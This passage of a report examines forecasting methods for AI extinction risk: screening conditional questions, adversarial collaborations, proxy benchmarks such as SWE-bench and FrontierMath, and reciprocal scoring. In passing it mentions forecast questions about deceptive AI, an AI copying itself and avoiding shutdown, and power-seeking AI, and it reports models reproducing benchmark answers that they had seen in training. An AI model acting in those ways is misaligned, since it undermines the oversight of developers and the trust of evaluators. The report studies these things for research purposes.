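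Part of this lead is unsurprising, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them and weren't trying to find signs of extinction. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers had screened their own 75 questions, mostly for high value, but picked the platform questions mainly by popularity. Some of the screening scores also came from the same eight superforecasters. Two of the interview questions had been picked at random from the lower half of the list, and one of these scored 0.02%, below most of the platform questions. The result therefore supports interviewing and screening together, but doesn't show how well screened platform questions would have done.

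The result also depends heavily on individual answers. One superforecaster gave the event in the question about shutting people out only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the formula, the question was worth 25% of the maximum to this person and an average of about 0.5% to the other seven. Leaving out this answer would cut the average value of the interview questions for 2030 by roughly a third.

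The superforecasters' judgements also changed between rounds. They spent about a minute on each question in the screening round and about twenty in the main survey. For the 2030 questions, the two sets of values had almost no correlation (0.03). The person who gave the 25% answer in the main survey had valued that question at 1.8% in the screening round and the virus question at 43%, although the wording of the virus question changed between rounds. For later dates the overall correlation was 0.99, apparently because one extreme answer appeared in both rounds, as most individual questions correlated weakly.

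So a panel of eight can give some evidence that one group of questions is better than another. It cannot rank the questions within a group, and after correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two. An organiser with a similar panel should keep several questions that scored well and look at each person's answers, because a single outlier may be a mistake or a view that a larger panel would share.

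The ranking also depends on who is on the panel. Eleven experts, who put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, rated some of the same questions, with four to six answering each. The question they found most valuable was whether, in 2070, the world would still lack an aligned AGI, meaning one that reliably has the goals its developers intended. The experts gave it 15% of the maximum value, and the superforecasters gave it 0.4%. The virus question ranked fourth of thirteen among the superforecasters and twelfth among the experts.

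The interviews turned up ideas that the platforms had missed, which is better evidence that they are useful. One team member compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with existing platform questions and found that only two were fully or mostly covered. This was one person's judgement, but it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about how they would react to future events. To save labour, McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. They also found that experts were much keener to propose questions than to rate them.

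### Waiting for the answers

None of the 13 rated interview questions comes due before 2030, though some could resolve "yes" sooner. For example, the one about deceptive AI would do so if a leading laboratory publicly reported that one of its most advanced systems had behaved deceptively. The earliest deadline on the full list is 2026, for an unrated question about AI systems writing academic reviews and commercial apps. One of its criteria is a survey of leading mechanical engineers, which somebody would have to carry out. Many of the other questions depend on expert panels that don't yet exist. An organiser who publishes such questions should also budget for resolving them.

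In August 2024 the institute posted the target question and four of the best nearer questions as a public series, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), along with forecasts of the target given each answer. Few people took part. By that December, Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) had 22 forecasters, who gave a 69% chance that the response would be insufficient. This public question is conditional on the deaths, while the original question was whether the deaths *and* the poor response would both happen. The 69% therefore cannot replace the 6% that superforecasters gave the original question in the tree.

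The institute posted the same pairs on Manifold, where all of them were still open in May 2026. The prices on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* show how easily a thinly traded tree becomes inconsistent. Traders put extinction at 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and at 5% if it doesn't, so their overall forecast must be between 5% and 13%. They also put extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 and at 13% if they don't, so the overall forecast must also be between 13% and 45%. Apart from rounding, it can fall in both ranges only if it is exactly 13%, with traders certain that revenue will keep doubling and that no such shutdown will happen. An organiser can run this check on any set of conditional forecasts without waiting for an outcome.

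McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their forecasters again after the 2030 questions resolve. That would show whether they change their minds by as much as they said they would, which is an assumption behind the value of information calculation.

### Questions that might settle a disagreement

The eight superforecasters had already spent weeks discussing AI risk with people who were far more worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023. Neither group was a random sample. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

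Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", nearer questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. They were forecasting the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

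Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers then estimated how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap. One of the questions expected to narrow it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap for the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

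This is less than one might expect from eight weeks of searching, but such questions are rare for a mathematical reason. To illustrate an informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a concerned participant at 25% who gives some event a 20% chance, and who would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. They also imagine a sceptic at 1% who gives an event the same 20% chance, and who would move to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. Suppose both have the same event in mind. The gap between them would shrink from 24 points to about 3 if it happened and grow to about 29 if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, or 24 points, the same as before.

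Each person's forecast today is the average of the two forecasts they may hold later, weighted by how likely they think the event is. If two people agree on that likelihood, the expected gap between their forecasts stays the same, provided that the more worried person would remain more worried either way. The expected gap can shrink only if they also disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose the concerned participant gives the event a 60% chance, and would move from 25% to 35% if it happened and to 10% if it didn't. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move from 1% to 5.5% or 0.5%. An observer who gives the event a compromise probability of 29% would expect the gap to fall from 24 points to about 15.

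The small effect of the METR question suggests that the two camps had fairly similar expectations of the near future, or that nothing likely to happen by 2030 would change their views much. The first explanation has some support from an earlier tournament run by the same institute, in which experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term progress in AI but disagreed about extinction.

The 5% is for a single question. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it did not ask how the cruxes were related, so it cannot say how much several answers together would close the gap. Unclear wording may also have hidden some disagreement. A reader of the institute's LessWrong post could not tell whether one criterion for the METR question meant restarting spare copies or breaking into secure computing clusters, which would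 be much harder.

Most of the remaining disagreement concerned the more distant future. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median date by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping events was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and doubted arguments that needed many steps. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. One reader of the institute's summary replied that people who predict a break with history mostly have to argue from theory,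 so the concerned group may not favour theoretical arguments in general.

Many of these disagreements have no event before 2030 that would test them, and even a clear winner on the near-term questions might not be right about 2100. The organiser can still learn which evidence each side would accept. The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without any. Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. A question about whether those peers will change their minds may score well, but it doesn't show the organiser what would persuade them.

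### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

The experts in the tree study thought extinction would be about twice as likely if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Aldred asked the Forecasting Research Institute why such a warning would not reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts might not expect this kind of harm to provoke much of a response. In the project with the two camps, the concerned group said it would be *less* worried after a series of incidents that killed many people or did great damage, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

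A warning can be a sign of danger and also reduce that danger. A conditional forecast mixes the two, because it estimates what else is probably true if the event happens. This makes it the right forecast for deciding which events to watch, but not for deciding whether to bring an event about.

A conditional forecast can badly mislead such a person, as a made-up example based on Karger and colleagues' mask mandates shows. Suppose a coming wave of disease is equally likely to be severe or mild, and a mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either case. A severe wave would kill 200,000 people without a mandate and 180,000 with one, while a mild wave would kill 50,000 without a mandate and 45,000 with one. The government is 80% likely to impose a mandate if the wave is severe but only 20% likely if it is mild.

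Someone who learns there is a mandate should therefore think the wave is 80% likely to be severe and expect 0.8 × 180,000 + 0.2 × 45,000 = 153,000 deaths. Without a mandate, they should expect 0.2 × 200,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = 80,000. Both forecasts are correct, but a careless reader would conclude from the difference that a mask mandate causes 73,000 deaths.

If the question stipulates that the mandate is adopted immediately with all else equal, the wave is as likely to be severe as before. The forecasts are then 0.5 × 180,000 + 0.5 × 45,000 = 112,500 deaths with a mandate and 125,000 without one, so the policy would save 12,500 lives.

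In a question comparing outcomes with and without a policy, "all else equal" should apply only up to the date of adoption, so that forecasters can include the policy's consequences. If masks made people more willing to go out, for instance, that would be part of a mask mandate's effect. The question should also specify the alternative, such as no mandate for the rest of the year, since otherwise some forecasters will assume that the government adopts one a month later.

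An organiser should not put these answers into the formula for the value of information, which requires the forecasts for "yes" and "no" to average out to today's forecast. In the example, today's forecast of 116,500 deaths is halfway between the conditional forecasts of 153,000 and 80,000. The two causal answers average 118,750 instead, because they leave out the government's tendency to act when action is most needed.

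The same caution applies to the trees that McCaslin and colleagues published, because the links in them did not have to be causal. Both groups rated extinction as more likely if developers had to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050, by an average factor of 2.4 for the superforecasters and 1.4 for the experts. Presumably they took the shutdown as a sign of danger, not a cause of it. When a tree includes an event that a decision-maker controls, the organiser should ask forecasters how likely the final outcome is if they learn that the event has happened, and separately how likely it is if the decision-maker brings the event about immediately.

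## Using proxy questions that will resolve

When an event in a conditional tree happens, or its deadline passes without it, the organiser gains evidence about the target question. The organiser also learns which forecasters were right, which may help in deciding whose view of the target to trust. A question can serve one purpose without the other. For example, the price of hydrogen in 2024 is no evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction, but forecasts of it may still help to show who forecasts well.

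### What a "yes" is worth

In one example from Tereick's *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, the target question is whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of cognitive tasks fifty years from now. The proxy is whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within five years. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, well within the five years.

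Tereick evaluates a proxy by its sensitivity, which is the chance of a "yes" if the target will come true, and its specificity, which is the chance of a "no" if it won't. Suppose a forecaster began with a 40% chance of broadly superhuman AI, and thought the medal had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. If the target won't come true, the medal still has a 20% chance. After the medal, her forecast should be

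P(target | yes) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 67%.

If the five years had passed without a medal, the same calculation would have taken her down to 25%.

An organiser can easily make a proxy perfect on one of the two measures by making it very poor on the other. In Tereick's example, the organiser asks whether AI will be broadly superhuman within five years. That proxy never gives a false alarm, but it will probably resolve "no" even if the target comes true decades later.

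The 67% assumes that the forecaster is sure of her 60% and 20%. She may instead think there is an even chance that contest mathematics has nothing to do with broad ability, in which case a medal is equally likely whether or not the target will come true. Averaging the two possibilities weakens the update:

| What she believes about the link | Medal if target comes true | Medal if it doesn't | Forecast after the medal |
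|---|---|---|---|
| The medal is a sign of broad ability | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Even chance that it is unrelated, and 36% likely regardless | 48% | 28% | 53% |
| Even chance that it is unrelated, and 90% likely regardless | 75% | 55% | 48% |

In the second row, 36% is the chance she already gave the medal, so winning it doesn't change her doubts about the link, and her forecast rises by exactly half as much. The third row shows that a proxy coming true can be evidence against its relevance. There, she suspected that contest problems might just be easy for computers. The medal raises the probability of that from 50% to 71%, so her forecast of the target rises by only 8 points.

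According to Tereick, the link between a proxy and its target is also stronger when both depend on the same deep facts, such as the physical limits on improving computers. The more the proxy depends on accidents, such as office politics at a leading AI company in the year it resolves, the less its answer reveals about the target.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about 2100?

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to answer this question. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI, both for the next few years and for 2100. The institute rewarded them for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

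In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar reports that the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the 29 AI experts who answered and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters. Four months of discussion did not materially move either group, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that then occurred:

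| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts did better on all four questions. If the four results had been independent, the experts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But general improvements in language models helped with all four, so the evidence is closer to that of a single question on which the experts gave a probability two to four times higher.

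On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in AI, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

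Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

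The institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Using such questions to choose advisers on extinction is risky, because someone who always predicted "no change" would build a strong record and never warn of anything unprecedented.

Short-run accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with forecasts of each long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were therefore no more likely to agree with the experts than with the superforecasters. The accuracy scores apparently combine questions on all subjects, so a connection specific to AI could have been missed.

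One likely reason is that, as Karger and colleagues found, those most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. Two people who give the same short-run forecasts will get the same score, so scoring them can't show which is right about extinction. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked more freely for evidence to confirm their views when they were less likely to get embarrassing feedback. But participants could also have sincerely disagreed about how short-run progress bears on the risk of extinction.

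A survey by the AI Digest points to the same difficulty. It asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to forecast developments in 2025. The research group Epoch AI reports in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect a long wait either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, or because they expect fast progress but think benchmarks mean little. A resolved benchmark question can count against only the first view.

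A forecaster's record on one subject may not carry over to another. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), which examines forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years made in 1988 and 1997, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise gave no advantage. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, adds that people who practise on short-term questions may learn habits that hurt them on long-term ones, such as lowering their initial estimates of how fast things will change.

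The tournament's experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the original report quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute plans to compare the two groups' accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the later questions should be more informative. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% probability and the superforecasters 1%, so the answer could help show which group was more accurate, though it depends on one person's judgement.

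Until then, an organiser can reasonably use short-run scores to screen out people who forecast badly, but not to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

### How proxies wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model has to change the code to pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and it quickly became a standard measure of AI's ability to write software. The AI Digest's forecasters expected the best score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 80.9%.

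Someone using the benchmark as a proxy might have concluded that AI was improving more slowly than expected. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling. It estimated that only 5–10% of the problems had errors, so it doubted that faulty problems were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. Engineers found material flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task description never mentioned. If passing those 82 problems requires luck or prior knowledge, a model with neither could score at most about 84% on the benchmark.

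Models had prior knowledge of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2's reasoning also drew on the software's later release notes while solving a task whose tests required an option that the description did not clearly ask for. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which had been in use for 18 months.

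Many laboratories had also optimised their models for the benchmark, and some people's job was to raise the score, according to Epoch AI. Such effort weakens a proxy by making a "yes" more likely even if the target won't come true. In the Olympiad example, suppose that training for the contest raised the chance of a medal from 60% to 75% if broadly superhuman AI is coming, and from 20% to 50% if it isn't. A medal would then raise the forecaster's probability from 40% to only 50%, instead of 67%.

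Another benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the best models because they solve nearly all of it. Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of very difficult research-level mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 13% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026 the score had reached 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The next model will almost certainly score above 90% however AI develops, so forecasters would learn almost nothing from a question about that threshold.

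Even the size of the increase from 38% to 98% is hard to interpret, because some of it may have come from repairing the test. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems were faulty (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*), but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

At one point, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score in 2026 would be 90% or more. Under the market's rules, an updated version of the benchmark counts if it has "comparable difficulty", but traders could dispute whether a version that makes faulty problems solvable meets that condition.

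Harder problems can remain after a test is saturated. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked AI systems to prove or disprove them. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. An organiser who had only the saturated test would form a very different impression of the model from one who had only *FrontierMath Erdős*.

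Proxies can also disappear or change while a question is open. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' persuasion risk rating from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores improved significantly after a February 2026 upgrade to the software Epoch AI uses to run the benchmark, so a forecaster who judged the models' abilities correctly could still have predicted the wrong score.

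Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to the effects of AI on society. The same forecasters predicted a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, and the result was 1.13. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

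### Combining proxies and retiring them

An organiser can guard against these failures by using several proxies, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend indicators that correlate strongly with the target but weakly with each other.

In the Olympiad example, a "yes" was three times as likely if the target would come true as if it would not. A "yes" of the same strength from a second proxy, related to the first only through the target, would raise the forecaster's probability from 67% to 86%. If the second proxy duplicated the first, she should stay at 67%.

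A varied set of proxies for AI's ability in mathematics might combine a private benchmark, a list of open problems and a measure of what mathematicians do. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports one such measure. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Authors may simply have become more willing to admit using AI. But developers cannot raise this share by training on test answers, so it is unlikely to fail in the same way as a benchmark.

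Tereick gives a reason to have domain experts suggest the proxies, as they did for the conditional trees. Experts can distinguish more possible futures than outsiders can, even if they are no better at assigning probabilities to them.

Before collecting forecasts, the organiser should also write down when each proxy will be retired. For a benchmark, reasonable conditions would be:

- The best score comes within five points of the highest score that a model could honestly get. On SWE-bench Verified this would have meant retirement at about 79%, while a rule that waited for 95% would have kept the benchmark in use long after it stopped being informative.
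- An independent audit finds that more than 5% of the problems are faulty.
- A leading model can reproduce answers that it should not have seen.
- The owner changes the problems or the testing software, unless the organiser can run the old version alongside the new one and measure the difference.

The exact thresholds matter less than fixing them in advance and naming someone with no stake in the score to apply them. An organiser who decides after seeing the result may be tempted to discard proxies that went against their own view. Forecasters who expect this also have less reason to be honest, as they do when an organiser checks only odd-looking answers.

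An organiser who retires a proxy should stop drawing new conclusions from it, but shouldn't automatically cancel the forecasts already made. Forecasts of a published score can still count if the score was published, although a fault in the test makes them weaker evidence of skill. The organiser should cancel a question only under a rule that applies regardless of the answer.

The organiser should also track the link between proxy and target. At the start, and perhaps every six months, they should ask forecasters for the probability of the target if the proxy resolves "yes" and if it resolves "no", and keep the dated answers. Suppose the Olympiad forecaster had said that a medal would move her from 40% to 67%, but after the medal she says 45%. The small change is reasonable if she had already lowered her conditional forecast because laboratories had begun training for the contest. If she thought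 of this only after the medal, she may be making excuses.

The persuasion tournament provides a starting point for such a record. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The median among superforecasters who answered was 1%, up from 0.225% without the condition. The experts' median was 6%, up from 2%. The definitions of extinction differed slightly between the two questions, so the changes are approximate. They still suggest that most of the disagreement would remain if AGI arrived, since the experts' median would be six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without the condition.

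Nobody can score these conditional forecasts in time, so an organiser who wants to reward careful ones has to compare them with other people's.

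## Rewarding forecasters for predicting other forecasters

An organiser can pay this week for a forecast about 2100 if the payment depends on what other forecasters say. Reciprocal scoring does this by rewarding people for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The hope is that the best way to predict people who have studied a question carefully is to study it carefully too. Its success depends largely on what forecasters expect of each other, which was already a problem in older, simpler schemes.

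### From matching a partner to matching a crowd

The simplest scheme, output agreement, rewards people for giving the same answer. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same label. The game banned some words and paired players at random for each picture to keep them from agreeing on a code. The game was a cheap way to label large numbers of images.

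But players have no reason to type a label that their partner wouldn't. Suppose a player recognises an Iberian lynx, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that her partner will type "Iberian lynx" and an 80% chance that he will type "lynx". She does best by typing "lynx", so the organiser never learns the species. Waggoner and Chen showed in 2014 that such games can at best elicit common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that the others know.

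In 2017 Witkowski and colleagues proposed replacing the partner with a crowd. Their proper proxy scoring rules work like the Brier score, but use a combination of other people's forecasts, such as the average, in place of the outcome. A forecaster who reports q when the crowd's average is m pays a penalty of (q − m)², so her expected penalty is

(q − E[m])² + Var(m),

where E[m] is the average she expects and Var(m) measures her uncertainty about it. Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when she reports E[m]. She therefore does best by being honest only if she expects the crowd's average to equal her own belief.

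This condition holds for someone who trusts the crowd completely. If she would adopt whatever figure she saw the crowd give, her current belief must already equal the figure she expects. But someone who believes 30% and expects the crowd to say 20% will report 20%. Lehmann reports that Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't fully guarantee honesty.

The rules have done fairly well in practice. Lehmann cites an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues (2025) on low-probability events, in which proxy scoring produced more accurate forecasts than simply asking for them, and did about as well as the Brier score. An earlier study by Court and colleagues (2018) is harder to interpret. It paid people more the closer their predictions of a film's box-office revenue were to the median prediction. Their predictions were better than random guessing, but much worse than their answers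 to other questions scored on actual outcomes. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, so the scoring may not explain the gap.

### Two teams that predict each other

Reciprocal scoring uses forecasters chosen for their skill instead of a general crowd. In the version that Karger and colleagues introduced in 2021, the organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate with each other. Teammates share evidence and argue freely, then each submits a forecast. Each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks as the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median grows. Using the median stops a few extreme forecasts from moving the target. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

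Karger and colleagues illustrate what could go wrong with an example in which three forecasters each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can submit 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. All three submitting the same number is therefore an equilibrium, whichever number it is. The organiser can't rule out the low-effort answers, because only the modelling would reveal that they are wrong.

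Karger and colleagues then assume that Anna always does the modelling, that Bob and Charlie know at least one person will, and that everyone expects those who do the modelling to reach the same answer. They conclude that only the equilibrium at 500 million remains, but this does not strictly follow from the prize they describe. If Charlie submits 0, his answer differs from Anna's and nobody can win, so Bob would gain nothing by modelling. Bob and Charlie can therefore both skip the modelling, each because he expects the other to.

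Paying forecasters by their distance from the other team's median doesn't remove this problem. If Anna is on a team with eleven people who submit 0, the team's median is 0, and the other team does best by predicting 0. Forecasters have to believe that *most* of the other team will do the work.

This is why Karger and colleagues want to recruit people who value their reputation for rigour. They also suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and holding a contest for the best explanations. Scott Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* that weak forecasters would make strong ones give worse answers, because the strong ones would correctly predict the weak answers. Forecasters therefore need to be good and to know that the others are good.

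Friends on opposite teams could also agree in advance on a number to report. In experiments with a related scheme, players learned to coordinate on false reports. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

### The pull toward what everyone already thought

The 2021 paper also contains a mathematical model of why honesty should pay. Let θ be the true value, such as the number of deaths. Each forecaster does some research and gets an estimate x, which equals θ plus a random error that is smaller the more effort they make. They then choose a forecast f to minimise

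α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize for matching. The best forecast is a weighted average of what they expect the truth to be and what they expect the others to say:

f = w E[θ] + (1 − w) E[f̄], with w = α / (α + π).

Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters regard every value of θ as equally likely before doing any research. A forecaster whose research gives x then expects the truth to be x. If the others report what they found, she expects their average to be x too. Both parts of the formula give x, so she reports x.

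However, forecasters rarely start with so little information. Anyone asked about future pandemics knows something about past ones. The following calculation, an illustration made for this report and not taken from the paper, gives the forecasters a shared starting estimate, or common prior.

We measure everything relative to that starting estimate, so the estimate itself equals 0. We also assume that θ and the error in each person's research both have standard normal distributions. The starting estimate and the research are then equally reliable, so a forecaster whose research gives x should estimate θ as x/2 and, if she is honest, report x/2.

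Now suppose everyone else in a large group reports k times their own finding. Their errors cancel out, so their average is kθ, and our forecaster expects it to be kx/2. Her best forecast is

f = w(x/2) + (1 − w)(kx/2).

In equilibrium she behaves like everyone else, so f = kx. Dividing by x gives k = w/2 + (1 − w)k/2, and solving for k gives

k = w / (1 + w).

A forecaster who cares only about the truth has w = 1 and reports half of x, which is her honest estimate. At w = 0.5, she reports a third of x. At w = 0, she ignores x, and everyone submits the starting estimate.

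For example, suppose everyone starts by expecting 300 million deaths, give or take 100 million, and one person's equally uncertain research suggests 500 million. Their honest forecast is 400 million. If the reward gives equal weight to being right and to matching other forecasters, the forecast that maximizes their expected reward is 367 million. If it gives no weight to being right, that forecast falls to 300 million.

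The pull toward the starting estimate arises because each honest forecast already moves halfway toward it, and so does the average of many such forecasts. Someone predicting that average is also unsure what the others found, so she moves halfway again and reports a quarter of x. If everybody does this, the best answer becomes an eighth of x, and so on. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium in this example when forecasters are rewarded only for matching one another.

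Discussion within teams helps considerably. If twelve people pool their independent findings, the average finding deserves a weight of s = 12/13 instead of one half. When two such teams predict each other, the share they report is k = ws / (1 − (1 − w)s), which gives the following results:

| Weight on truth (w) | Share reported by people working alone in a large group | Share reported by two teams of twelve |
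|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 50% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 55% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

So teams that care moderately about the truth are nearly honest. But this requires twelve separate pieces of evidence, and a team has fewer if its members have all read the same three papers.

The weight w can also be the probability that the organiser scores a forecast against the actual outcome rather than against other forecasts. The third row of the table therefore also describes an organiser who can check one answer in ten, even if forecasters care only about money. For a question about 2100, w has to come from forecasters' pride, curiosity or conscience. A larger prize for matching then lowers w, because it makes matching matter more relative to truth, whereas in the original model a larger prize only increases effort.

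In a 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues write that "the unknowability of priors is critical". They worry that one team will guess the other's biases and copy them, for example by predicting that a team of China hawks will exaggerate the risk of biological war. They rely on superforecasters partly because their biases are hard to guess. In the calculation above, however, forecasters have no biases and still move toward the starting estimate because they all share it.

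### Evidence that only one person has

A forecaster may have read an important article in a language that few others know. If she thinks the other team has missed it, she does best by ignoring it.

Karger and colleagues address this problem with large teams. Suppose each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should take the article into account.

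However, the result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each person has only a 1% chance of finding the article, there is a 61% chance that all 50 will miss it. Suppose the article raises her own forecast from 20% to 40%, and she expects the other team's median to be 40% if anyone there finds it and 20% otherwise. Her best report is 39.9% when each person has a 10% chance, but only 27.9% when each has a 1% chance. Both figures depend on the assumption that a single person who finds the article will convince the rest of the team, since the median won't move otherwise.

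Reciprocal scoring therefore suits questions where the evidence is public but takes work to find and combine. It is a poor way to learn what an engineer knows from unpublished test results. Lehmann similarly argues that experts may hold back information that is unlikely to affect the other group's median.

Large teams also help only if members share what they find. A prize that depends only on a forecaster's own distance from the other team's median doesn't discourage sharing, but a contest that only the best few win does, because it makes teammates rivals. Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, expresses frustration with reciprocal scoring and proposes three other rules meant to encourage collaboration.

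### A test on questions that resolved

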